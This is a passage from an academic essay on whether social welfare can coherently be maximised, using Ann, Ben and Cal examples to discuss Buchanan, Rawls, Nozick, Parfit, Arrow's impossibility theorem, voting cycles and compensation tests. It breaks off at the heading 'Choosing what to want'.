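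Some choices will be too close for rough comparisons to settle. In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Chappell considers a rescuer who can save only one of two people whose lives are equally valuable. Adding a dollar bill to one side doesn't seem to make the choice any easier. A utilitarian can allow for this by treating the two lives as roughly equal in value, so that neither option has to be better than the other. The drawback is that this makes the ranking incomplete, and Bergson and Samuelson wanted a complete one.

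Buchanan's later view of utility would rule out even rough comparisons. If a person's utility does not exist apart from that person's choices, then no fact about Ann or Cal shows how her loss compares with his gain.

### Prudence for one person and for society

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they visit the dentist to avoid worse pain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this kind of reasoning from one person to the whole of society. They imagine an impartial spectator who sympathises with everybody, feels all their desires as if they were his own, and satisfies as many of them as he can. Rawls objected that this meant "conflating all persons into one", and concluded that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." The dental patient who bears the pain also gets the benefit, whereas Ann gives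 up 100 and Cal gets the benefit. Philosophers call Rawls's argument the separateness-of-persons objection. Buchanan had made a similar complaint in 1964, when he accused economists of slipping from reasoning about individuals to reasoning about society.

This is a good objection to anyone who infers the utilitarian sum directly from individual prudence. But Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that many arguments for utilitarianism take a different form. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, does not treat society as one person. They also quote R. M. Hare, who accepted the parallel with prudence but saw no problem with it. Hare thought that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests. A prudent person does this with his own present and future interests, and he can do the same with other people's interests without forgetting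 that they are different people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that many people think maximising within a life affects only one person, "a metaphysical unity", while maximising across lives affects many distinct people. Derek Parfit questioned this contrast in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that a person is nothing over and above a body, a brain and a series of connected experiences. He imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be him. Yet Parfit thought this would be about as good for him as ordinary survival, because what matters is psychological connection, and he would have that with both of them.

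The psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees. Ann at eight and Ann at eighty may have little in common, so making the child suffer for the old woman's benefit is somewhat like making one person suffer for another. Parfit concluded that the boundaries between lives are less deep than we suppose, and that it therefore matters less whether a gain and a loss occur in the same life.

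Parfit recognised that his argument can also lead away from utilitarianism. If the child and the old woman are almost like different people, perhaps we should be more reluctant to burden the child, and apply principles of fair distribution within lives as well as between them. A boundary can also be morally important even if it is metaphysically shallow. Ann will never have Cal's experiences, however loosely her own are connected, so she will not enjoy the extra 60 in Cal's life.

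Buchanan went further than Rawls and objected even to one voter's private ranking of societies. Hartmut Kliemt explains Buchanan's reasoning in the foreword to *Moral Science and Moral Order* (2001). In Buchanan's view, only individuals choose, never the group. Even if citizens adopted a script that fixed everyone's actions in advance, each would have chosen only whether to accept it. Someone who respects other people and knows he can't control their choices should look for terms they would agree to, and has no use for a welfare function covering all of them.

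This is too strict, because Ben can form an opinion of the transfer without making Ann's choice for her. He could even think the transfer would be good and still vote against it because she objects.

### Taking the money from Ann

Robert Nozick gave the separateness of persons a different emphasis in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that a person others use for their own benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", although "his is the only life he has". Buchanan found an older statement of the idea in Adam Smith. In a 1976 article that the Fraser Institute cites, he quoted Smith's view that it is unjust to hurt "in any degree" the interest of one order of citizens merely to promote that of another.

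But Cal also has only one life. If the government leaves the money with Ann, nothing compensates Cal for staying at 100. Chappell and Meissner argue that Ann is entitled to a veto only if she owes Cal nothing, and utilitarians think she does owe Cal something. Chappell and Meissner quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that it can be right to make one person worse off to benefit another.

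Nozick could answer that taking 100 from Ann is different from failing to give 60 to Cal. This is plausible if Ann had a right to the money. Nozick thought people own what they have acquired justly or received by voluntary transfer, so in his view, if Ann got her income in these ways, the government has no right to redistribute it.

Rawls reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His difference principle allows inequalities in goods such as income only if they benefit the worst-off group. He meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for single payments, but there would be a strong case under it for a tax system that raised the lowest income from 100 to 160, as the transfer does. Chappell and Meissner, drawing on Brink's *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (2020), add that Rawls's own view often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. So the fact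 that Ann and Cal are separate people cannot by itself settle whether to tax Ann. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement between Rawls and Nozick to their different ideas of what is morally important about being a person.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), treated morality as a bargain among separate people who each want to do as well as they can. He defined a person's relative concession as the fraction of their greatest possible gain that they give up, and argued that rational bargainers would make the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose Ann and Cal could earn an extra 60 by working together, and the most either could gain is the full 60. If they split it equally, each concedes a half, while a split of 40 and 20 would make one of them concede two thirds. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten would leave her relative concession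 at a half, so Gauthier does not have to compare the size of her gain with Cal's. A selfish Ann would gain nothing from the transfer, so it would not be part of any bargain.

### Buchanan's refusal of an outside standard

Buchanan agreed with all three philosophers that a larger total does not by itself justify Ann's loss. His method was closest to Rawls's. Liberty Fund (2013) describes both men as constructivists, who think that rules have authority because people choose them under suitable conditions, not because someone has independently discovered that they are right. But Rawls worked out what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and used the resulting principles to judge existing societies.

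Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, declined to describe a good society, because he claimed no right to impose his preferences on others, "even within the limits of persuasion". He held that an outside observer cannot say which outcomes are good apart from the process that leads to them. In his view, whatever "tends to emerge" from people's free choices is good, provided they treat one another with tolerance and respect. On this view, the outcome is good whether Ann freely gives Cal 60 or freely gives him nothing.

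According to Kliemt, Buchanan thought that people who could not bind themselves to keep an agreement might adopt the difference principle to make the agreement hold. If Cal would do better by breaking the rules than by living under them on 100, Ann has a selfish reason to accept rules that guarantee him more. This explains why people might agree to help the worst off, and it doesn't assume that justice requires them to.

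Buchanan rejected Nozick's view that people have natural rights which settle who owns what. When Robin Hood and Little John meet in the middle of a footbridge wide enough for one, no natural rule determines which of them must go back, so somebody has to define and enforce their rights. Kliemt also recalls Buchanan's question about Nozick's best-known example, the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who grows rich because fans gladly pay to see him. If Chamberlain had immigrated, would he be entitled to everything he earns in his new country, or only to what he could have earned in the old one? Suppose Ann could have earned only 300 where she came from. The other 700 of her 1,000 then depends on the people she now lives among and the rules they keep, which makes it harder to say that the whole sum belonged to her before anyone agreed to anything.

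Gauthier, too, applied a standard that Buchanan rejected. He thought reason determines one fair division of the gains, and he excluded from the starting point any advantage people had gained by making others worse off. Buchanan left the division to the parties and wrote, "We start from here, from where we are".

Buchanan summed up his position as "Each man counts for one, and that is that". This is very close to Bentham's rule that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. Buchanan also warned that an individualist who gives people different weights is playing at being God, but this warning does not apply to the plain utilitarian sum, which weights everyone equally. To exclude that sum as well, he had to mean that each person has an equal say, like the duck shooter's, rather than equal weight in a total.

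Buchanan claimed that the priority of individual liberty follows from the methodology of individualism and not from any philosopher's values. It doesn't, because an economist can explain everything that happens in politics by individual choices and still think that a government should tax Ann. Kliemt more convincingly describes a "quasi-Kantian" respect for each person's autonomy as the one exception to Buchanan's view that people invent standards of justice rather than discover them. Buchanan required this respect whether or not anybody had voted for it, so it is an outside standard.

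### Outweighing a loss without cancelling it

Critics often say that anyone who weighs Ann's loss against Cal's gain treats them as interchangeable. Norcross, in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), complains that people often make this separateness charge but rarely explain it. He divides it into an objection to adding up the value of different people's gains and losses, and an objection about how we ought to act. Someone can accept one and reject the other. Ben might agree that the transfer would make the outcome better and still deny that the government may take Ann's money.

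Chappell illustrates the charge of interchangeability with the example of Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poisoned people. She values people only as contributions to total welfare, which is the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that this is a deep moral mistake.

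A utilitarian can instead value each person's welfare separately and equally. If she could save only one of two victims, she would feel torn because she wants both to live, and she would later regret the other's death for that person's sake. By contrast, someone who invests $5 and gets $10 back has nothing to regret, since both sums matter only as parts of his wealth. In Chappell's view, a benefit to one person can outweigh a smaller harm to another, but it does not cancel the harm. An official who thought this way could approve the transfer and still be sorry for Ann.

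This seems to answer the charge that weighing people's interests must merge them. But Ann is still 100 poorer, whether or not the official is sorry. Chappell treats any remaining complaint as a disagreement about which acts are right, for which critics need a separate argument. He also admits that nobody can have a particular concern for someone she has never heard of, only a general concern for the welfare of unknown people. Officials who set taxes for millions are nearly always in this position, so they may, with better reason, think much as Connie does in practice.

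Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a version of utilitarianism can add up interests while giving priority to the worse off, and that this is compatible with the separateness of persons. In his 2020 essay he adds that separateness raises, but does not answer, the question of how far to add up benefits. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, examines several interpretations of separateness and concludes that none is a ground for rejecting aggregation.

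### Many small gains against one large loss

The transfer involves one person's loss and one person's gain, so judging it doesn't require adding up several people's benefits. Someone who refuses to add benefits across people may still have to compare the loss with the gain. Thomas Nagel, for example, suggested choosing the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. To apply this, Ben must decide whether Ann has more reason to complain about losing 100 than Cal has about missing out on 60. Ann's complaint is larger if measured in money, but Cal's is larger if measured in log utility.

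If gains and losses are added up across people, many small gains can outweigh one person's severe loss. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To spare him an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. Most people would help Jones however large the audience was, but a utilitarian must let him suffer if enough people are watching.

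Parfit argued that this intuition is unreliable. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we could face this choice once for each person. Choosing the year every time would give everyone one extra year, while choosing the minutes every time would give everyone about a million minutes, or two years. Always preferring the larger individual benefit would therefore leave everyone about a year worse off.

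Buchanan could accept this result. The people who give up a year also receive the minutes, so all of them could vote for the policy, as people in *The Calculus of Consent* might vote for a rule under which they sometimes lose. Jones is in a different position unless he can expect to gain from similar decisions in future. Chappell and Meissner try to extend Parfit's argument to single cases. They reason that the value of giving everyone a minute does not depend on how often we do it, so if it is the better choice when repeated, it is also the better choice once. But this assumes that each choice has a value that we can add to the others, and somebody who objects to adding benefits across people is likely to reject this.

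### Incoherent or only objectionable

Of the four charges, only the charge that one person's gain cannot be compared with another's loss would make the utilitarian criterion incoherent. If neither evidence nor ethical judgement could settle whether Cal's gain was larger or smaller than Ann's loss, there would be no sum to maximise. Rough comparisons are enough to rank some policies, so a critic would have to show that no such comparison is possible. Robbins's argument does not show this, since he allowed comparisons as value judgements. Buchanan's case for incoherence therefore depends on his more radical claim that utility does not exist apart from choice.

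Nobody enjoys the total, and no single person both bears Ann's loss and receives Cal's gain. These facts refute a utilitarian who thinks of society as a large person with a welfare of its own, but not one who cares about Ann and Cal separately and thinks the transfer would do more good than harm.

The objection to imposing losses is moral, and it applies even if gains and losses can be meaningfully added across people. Nozick could support the objection with Ann's natural right to her income, but Buchanan did not believe in such rights. He had to rely on his premise that no one should impose a ranking on people who have not agreed to it, and a utilitarian can reject that premise without contradiction.

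## Whether society's choices must be consistent

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few modest conditions can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society. Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a society to be consistent, even though the theorem could be used to argue that social welfare is an incoherent idea.

### A cycle of majorities

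In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson imagine a city council deciding what to build on a vacant lot. Suppose its members are Ann, Ben and Cal.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Park | Garage | School |
| Second choice | Garage | School | Park |
| Third choice | School | Park | Garage |

Ann and Cal prefer the park to the garage, Ann and Ben prefer the garage to the school, and Ben and Cal prefer the school to the park. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. A ranking is transitive if, whenever it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The majority's ranking is not transitive, even though each member's is. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. According to Suzumura's *Introduction* (2001), Condorcet's first extended example was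 a vote on restricting trade.

Majority voting doesn't always produce cycles. The economist Duncan Black had shown in the 1940s that if the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies to either side of his favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, gives the example of a vote on high, medium or low spending on education. A cycle would need someone who wants low spending most and medium spending least, which Buchanan thought rather bizarre.

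Majority votes on how to divide money do not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have 100 to share. A split of 60 for Ann and 40 for Ben loses to one that gives Ben 60 and Cal 40. That loses to 60 for Cal and 40 for Ann, which in turn loses to the first split. However they divide the money, some pair can do better by taking from the third person.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one possible rule. With two people who each rank three options without ties, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and a rule can answer each pair with any of six social rankings. Suzumura calculates that this allows 6³⁶ different rules, or roughly 10²⁸. Nobody could check them one at a time, so Arrow wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all. Rules of this kind are social welfare functions in Arrow's sense, not Bergson's. The 1963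 version of the theorem has these conditions:

- The rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow called this collective rationality.
- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
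- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Arrow illustrated it with a club that gives a candidate four points for each first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. Two members rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y dies before the count and the members score the remaining three candidates from three points down to one, x and z tie on 7. So x's win depended on y being in the race, even though every member preferred x to y.

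The proof is short for a council of two, Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann prefers the park to the garage and Ben prefers the garage to the park. A complete ranking must place one at least as high as the other. Suppose it places the park at least as high as the garage (if it does the reverse, the same argument works with Ann and Ben exchanged). By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way, wherever they rank the school.

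1. Let Ann rank park, garage, school, and let Ben rank garage, school, park. Both prefer the garage to the school, so society must too. Since the park is at least level with the garage, transitivity puts it above the school. Only Ann wanted that. By independence, she gets her way on park against school whenever Ben disagrees.
2. Let Ann rank park, school, garage, and let Ben rank school, garage, park. Society puts the park above the school by step 1, and the school above the garage because both agree. So it puts the park above the garage, and Ann wins outright on that pair as well.
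3. Let Ann rank garage, park, school, and let Ben rank school, garage, park. Society puts the garage above the park because both agree, and the park above the school by step 1. So it puts the garage above the school, and Ann wins again.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the options exchanged gives Ann her way on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, sets out a similar proof for larger groups. It starts from the smallest group that can get its way on some pair of options and shows that this group can have only one member.

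The utilitarian criterion escapes the theorem because it uses more than rankings. Suppose we could measure, in a common unit, how much each option is worth to each member. Let Ann's utilities for the park, garage and school be 10, 9 and 0, Ben's 0, 10 and 5, and Cal's 4, 0 and 10. These fit the rankings in the table. The totals are 14, 19 and 15, so the garage comes first, the school second and the park last. Ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle, because an option with a higher total than the second also has a higher total than the third. The sum does break Arrow's independence condition, because different utilities could fit the same rankings and give a different winner.

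Arrow excluded such information at the start because he thought comparing different people's utilities made no sense. His theorem therefore can't show that the utilitarian sum is incoherent, because anyone who thinks such comparisons are possible can reject his setup. Sen (1999) makes much the same diagnosis in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. He argues that economists who followed Robbins in giving up comparisons were left with about as much information as ballot papers provide, and that the impossibility followed from that.

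Defenders of the Bergson–Samuelson function replied that it needs to cover only people's actual tastes. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1952, in a passage Suzumura quotes, that if those tastes changed there would be "a new world and a new order", and the new ranking need not be related to the old one. Arrow thought economists should also examine how a society arrives at the values in such a function. Buchanan agreed but did not accept Arrow's standard for judging the process.

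### Why Buchanan welcomed cycles

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), Buchanan objected above all to the idea of collective rationality. In a passage quoted by Sugden, he wrote that calling a group rational or irrational gives it "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components". Nobody on the council holds the ranking that goes from park to garage to school and back to park. The ranking comes from three votes, each won by a different pair of people. In a line reproduced by Cafe Hayek, Buchanan held that voting and markets both grew out of a philosophy that "presumes no social utility".

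He also thought Arrow was wrong to put markets and voting in the same category. The council has to choose one building for everybody, but in a market Ann can buy bread while Ben buys cheese. According to Buchanan, the market "does not call upon individuals to make a decision collectively at all", so market choices are exactly as consistent as the individual choices that make them up.

His most original argument was that a cycle may be the best thing that can happen under majority rule. Suppose Ann and Ben form a stable majority and split the 100 between them every year, with 60 for Ann, 40 for Ben and nothing for Cal. If the three possible majorities take turns instead, each person gets 60 one year, 40 another and nothing in a third, or 100 over three years. Looking back in 2003, Buchanan described a settled result as "the permanent imposition of the majority's will" on the people it outvoted.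 He said he had always cared more about protecting minorities than about stable results from majority rule.

### Arrow's reply and the later verdicts

Arrow answered in the 1963 edition of his book, in a passage that Denis quotes. By "collective rationality" he had meant only that the social choices for a given set of individual rankings form an ordering, not that society has a mind. Arrow thought Buchanan's position so extreme that it ruled out the very concept of social welfare. He also noted that Buchanan and Tullock had since made the choice of a constitution the central step in their own theory. As Denis explains, a constitution restricts how a society may choose, and so do Arrow's conditions.

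Denis sides with Arrow and advises readers to give Buchanan's analysis no weight. In another article of the same year, Buchanan himself used "rationality" in Arrow's thin sense, to mean a transitive ranking. Denis also thinks that markets do make collective decisions, because people who buy and sell for their own reasons jointly determine who ends up with what, whether or not they mean to. A council doesn't need a cycle to keep a matter open, because Arrow's ranking covers only the options available today. If it ranks the park first this year, it can rank the park last next year, when it knows more.

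That is a good answer if the worry is that people will learn something new, but Cal has a different problem. His preferences are the same every year, he loses every year, and he gets a turn only if the majority breaks up. On markets, Denis is right that everybody's purchases add up to one distribution of goods. But Arrow also required the distributions a market produces in different circumstances to fit a single ranking, and Ann and Ben have no obvious reason to want that when they go shopping.

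Boettke and Leeson, who admire Buchanan, make their own use of the theorem. They argue that a socialist planner needs a coherent ranking of society's ends, which Arrow showed to be unavailable without a dictator, whereas a market needs no such ranking. This argument works against a planner who claims to carry out society's own preferences, but not against one who openly uses his own values, since one person's ranking can easily be consistent. Buchanan objects that nobody agreed to be governed by that planner's values, and Arrow's theorem is irrelevant to this objection.

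Sugden defends the 1954 article, which he calls under-appreciated. In his view, demanding collective rationality means treating the combined result of many people's choices as if a single agent had chosen it. In the 1970s he made a similar criticism of Amartya Sen's work on liberty, and Buchanan approved of it.

In 1970 Sen published a puzzle about two people and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would next like to read it himself. Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book. To respect their choices, society must rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so society's ranking goes in a circle. Sugden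 thinks the problem comes from trying to express liberty as part of a ranking for society. On a view like Buchanan's, each man controls his own reading, and if both want the prude to read the book, they can make a contract.

Sen (1995), in *Rationality and Social Choice*, separated the procedures a society uses to make decisions from judgements about what would be better for it. He granted that Buchanan had reason to doubt that procedures must be consistent in the way a person is. But somebody who judges that a park would be better for a town than a garage, the garage better than a school, and the school better than the park has made a mistake, even though the town has no mind. This distinction seems right, because it allows a council's decisions to be inconsistent without making the council irrational, and still allows a person to rank societies consistently.

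Dropping the requirement that society's choices be consistent does not avoid Arrow's theorem. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, extended Arrow's result without using "any notion of 'social rationality'". Other theorists have tried weakening the requirement instead, but *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) reports that this offers "little relief". *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) is closer to Buchanan's view. It calls transitivity "unnecessarily restrictive" for social choice and suggests that we take it for granted because we are used to scores and grades.

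### What a cycle costs

Buchanan's argument for rotation works best when the prize is money that people can divide afresh every year. It works less well for buildings, because replacing them costs money. Suppose the lot is now a park, and each change of use costs every member 10 in tax. If Ben and Cal would each gain more than 10 from replacing the park with a school, they vote for the school. Ann and Ben then vote to replace the school with a garage, and Ann and Cal vote to replace the garage with a park. The town has its park back, and each member is 30 poorer. All three would have been better off keeping the original park. One can object to this outcome without believing in a group mind, because the loss falls on Ann, Ben and Cal as individuals.

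A cycle also doesn't guarantee that people take turns. If the council holds two votes and then stops, whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. If the park meets the garage first, the park wins and then loses to the school. If the garage meets the school first, the garage wins and then loses to the park. If the school meets the park first, the school wins and then loses to the garage. A chairman who knows the table can therefore get his favourite every year, and Cal may be no better off than under a stable majority.

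Arrow gave a reason of this kind for wanting transitivity. In the 1963 edition he argued that a society's final choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it, and that transitivity ensures this. His argument does not require society to be anything more than the individuals in it.

### The Scitovsky reversal

Denis speculates that markets might escape Arrow's theorem for a reason Buchanan did not give. Buyers bid in money, and we can compare a bid of £6 with one of £5. But what a good is worth to someone depends on what he already has, and this was enough to make the Kaldor–Hicks test contradict itself.

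Suppose the only goods are bread and cheese, and (2, 0) means two units of bread and no cheese. There are two possible states, X and Y.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Y | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

Ann and Ben both prefer one unit of each good to two units of the same good.

In a move from Y to X, Ann gains a loaf and Ben loses a cheese. If Ann then gave Ben the extra loaf, she would have (1, 0), as before, and he would have (1, 1), which he prefers to the two cheeses he had in Y. If she kept back a crumb, both would be better off than in Y, so X passes the test against Y.

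In a move from X to Y, Ben gains a cheese and Ann loses a loaf. Ben could give Ann the extra cheese. He would then have (0, 1), as before, and she would have (1, 1), which she prefers to her original two loaves. If he kept a sliver of the cheese, both would be better off than in X. So Y passes the test against X.

A government that followed the test could switch back and forth between X and Y forever, counting every move as an improvement without ever paying any compensation. Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if the reverse change fails the test. That prevents the reversal but leaves X and Y unranked. Suzumura reports that William Gorman and others found that compensation tests could also produce intransitive rankings. A Bergson–Samuelson function avoids these problems because it gives X and Y each a single number.

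Buchanan's test doesn't have this problem either, because he required the winners to compensate the losers. Starting from Y, Ann and Ben could agree to move to X and hand over the loaf, and neither would then vote to go back. More generally, a series of unanimous votes can't return to its starting point if people's preferences are transitive and don't change, because each vote makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

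Where Ann and Ben end up still depends on where they begin. From Y they reach roughly (1, 0) for Ann and (1, 1) for Ben, and from X roughly (1, 1) for Ann and (0, 1) for Ben. Ann prefers the result reached from X and Ben the one reached from Y, so neither result could win a unanimous vote against the other. Buchanan's test is consistent, but it fails Arrow's requirement that the path should make no difference to the outcome.

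### Kaplow and Shavell on fairness

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School used a consistency argument against judging policies by more than individual welfare. Their 2001 article, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, concerns a function F that gives every state of society a score. F is non-welfarist if it gives different scores to any two states in which everybody is equally well off. They assume that everyone always wants more of some good, such as money, and that F is continuous, so a tiny change in how much of that good people have can't make the score jump.

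1. Take two states x and y in which each person has the same utility, but F(x) is greater than F(y). Call the difference *d*.
2. Give everybody in y a little more money, and call the result y⁺. By continuity, if the gift is small enough, the score rises by less than *d*. So F(y⁺) is still below F(x).
3. Everybody is better off in y⁺ than in y, and therefore better off than in x. But F ranks x higher.

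For instance, suppose an official scores legal systems by adding up people's incomes, with a bonus of 30 for a system that punishes people in proportion to their guilt. Ann, Ben and Cal are each equally well off under two systems, but only the first earns the bonus. If the second system gave each of them 5 more, its score would rise by only 15, so the official would still choose the first, even though all three would prefer the second.

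One reply is to give up continuity. The official could look first for anything that everybody prefers and consider fairness only when people disagree or don't care. He would then never go against a unanimous wish. Howard Chang, another law professor, defended a view of this sort. The drawback is that a gain of a penny for each person would be enough to override proportionate punishment.

In 2003, Chang, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden further objected that although the proof forces an evaluator to be indifferent between two states whenever everybody affected is indifferent, it does not determine how he should weigh people against one another when their interests conflict. He may then use facts other than their levels of satisfaction, as Fleurbaey and Maniquet do when they compare people by their shares of society's goods. The result is therefore far from a proof of utilitarianism.

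One could also reject the Pareto principle in some cases. Ann and Cal both wanted the dam only because they were sure of opposite things about the weather, and it is not obvious that an official should defer to such an agreement.

The theorem does not apply to Buchanan, although he cared about how a result comes about as well as what it is. It would apply if he gave consent a score and traded it off against income, but he had no scoring function. If Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer y⁺ to x, they can vote unanimously for y⁺, and Buchanan would not object. His view is less vulnerable here than that of Nozick, or of anyone else who thinks that rights should prevail even when everyone concerned would rather set them aside.

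### Weights that go in a circle

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva gave tax economists a way to account for fairness without a social welfare function. They wrote the phrase about "society's concerns for fairness" that Manski questioned. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), they kept the standard tax formulas but let the government choose the welfare weights directly, instead of deriving them from a function W. The government could give more weight to people who pay a lot of tax, or no weight to people who live on benefits but would work without them. A small reform is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

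The method is attractive because many people think about taxes in this way, and a utilitarian sum can't take that into account. Because the weights are never negative, the method also rules out small reforms that harm everybody. But it evaluates each small reform separately, with no overall objective to keep the reforms consistent with one another.

Itai Sher's *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2024) proves that judgements about small tax reforms add up to judgements about large ones, and that these conflict unless the welfare weights have a utilitarian structure. This means the weights must behave as if they came from adding up some measure of each person's utility.

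As a simplified example, suppose the government thinks hard work deserves a reward, so it counts Ben's welfare double while he works long hours and only once while he works short ones. It always counts Cal's welfare once. Ben is equally happy with long hours and higher pay or short hours and lower pay, so a trivial change in the tax rules can make him switch from one to the other without making anybody better or worse off.

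| Step | Ben's weight | Ben | Cal | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a scheme that helps Ben at Cal's expense | 2 | +10 | −15 | +5 |
| Tip Ben into short hours | 2, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abolish the scheme | 1 | −10 | +15 | +5 |
| Tip Ben back into long hours | 1, then 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government has now returned to its starting point, although it judged two of the steps to be improvements and two to be neutral. These judgements are inconsistent because Ben's weight changed when his welfare did not. If his weight had depended only on how well off he was, abolishing the scheme would have exactly cancelled the gain from starting it.

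Sher concluded that economists who want to include wider ethical values will have to change more than the weights. This supports defenders of W, because it suggests that a government that refuses to state an overall objective may contradict itself. Buchanan would have stopped the process at the first step. Cal loses 15 and would vote against the scheme unless Ben paid him, and Ben gains too little to do so.

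### The policies that agreement leaves unranked

Requiring unanimous agreement avoids all these contradictions because it ranks very few policies against each other. If each person is equally likely to favour either of two policies and decides independently, three people will all agree one time in four, ten people one time in 512, and thirty people about once in 537 million. Side payments make agreement much more likely when there is a net gain to share, as there was with the road and the swamp. They can't produce agreement on the transfer if Ann cares only about her own income.

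Unranked policies can't be treated as equally good. Incomes of 1,000, 400 and 100 are unranked against incomes of 900, 400 and 160, because Ann prefers the first set and Cal the second. Incomes of 1,001, 401 and 101 are also unranked against the second set, for the same reason. If "unranked" meant "equally good", the first and third sets would both be as good as the second, and so as good as each other. But everybody prefers the third to the first. Buchanan's test therefore has to leave some policies unranked, without even calling them equal, and in practice the existing state of affairs then continues.

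A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 explains why the gap is so large. Suppose we keep Arrow's other conditions but require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for indifference. There is then no dictator, but there is a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block a change when they don't. The group may be small, which few people would call democratic. If it includes everyone, the result is the unanimity rule. Buchanan's insistence on consent therefore does not refute Arrow, because it achieves consistency by giving every citizen a veto.

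The cycles also return once people agree unanimously to decide ordinary matters by majority, as *The Calculus of Consent* expects people to do. Requiring a larger majority reduces the danger. A cycle of three options involves three votes, and a voter with a transitive ranking can be on the winning side in at most two of them. At least one of the votes is therefore won with no more than two thirds of the voters. In a cycle of *k* options, the limit is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Wicksell's majority of three quarters thus rules out cycles of three options, and his seven eighths rules out cycles of up to seven. But fewer policies can win a larger majority, so a council that requires seven eighths of its members to agree may never build anything on the lot.

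## Whether welfare can be known apart from choice

In their theorems, Harsanyi and Arrow both take each person's preferences as given and ask how to combine them. Buchanan came to doubt that there was anything to combine, arguing that people have no utility functions until they choose. A government trying to add up the utilities of Ann, Ben and Cal would therefore have no figures to add.

### The omniscient designer

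In 1982 the political theorist Norman Barry wrote that the order of a market can look like the product of "some omniscient designing mind". In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), Buchanan explained that economists who make such remarks usually mean that a designer who knew everybody's utility function and the available resources could work out what each person would end up with under free trade, and hand out the goods accordingly. On this view, markets do better than planners only because no real planner knows so much.

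Buchanan called this emphasis on information misleading. He argued that people don't know what they will choose "until they enter the process", so even a designer who knew every existing fact could not know their choices in advance.

This claim is stronger than the familiar one that Cal has a utility function officials cannot see. A defender of social welfare functions can treat hidden utilities as a practical difficulty and reduce it with surveys and data on what people buy. But if Cal has no utility function until he chooses, better data will not help, and W(U₁, …, Uₙ) lacks the utilities it needs as inputs. The Fraser Institute attributes to Buchanan the view that people know their own interests better than anyone else. According to Cafe Hayek, he did not deny this but refused to rest his case on it.

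Buchanan did allow that, after Cal has done his shopping, an economist can write down a utility function that Cal acted "as if" he were maximising. Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, compares this with Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, in which a utility function summarises a person's choices without explaining them. Samuelson left the mind out of his theory, whereas Buchanan thought people form their preferences as they choose. Rizzo points out that Samuelson also assumed transitive choices, and it is hard to see why separate choices should be consistent if no preferences exist beforehand. Buchanan has the same problem, because only stable, transitive preferences guarantee that unanimous votes won't go in a circle.

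Buchanan thought that nobody could know people's choices in advance unless those people lacked free will. As a counterexample, Sugden says that over five years he had hundreds of chances to choose between coffee and Coke and, as far as he remembers, always chose coffee. Anyone could have predicted this, yet he felt free every time. Buchanan's claim is more plausible for unfamiliar decisions, such as Rizzo's example of writing a living will, where people may have no settled preference.

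### Choosing what to want

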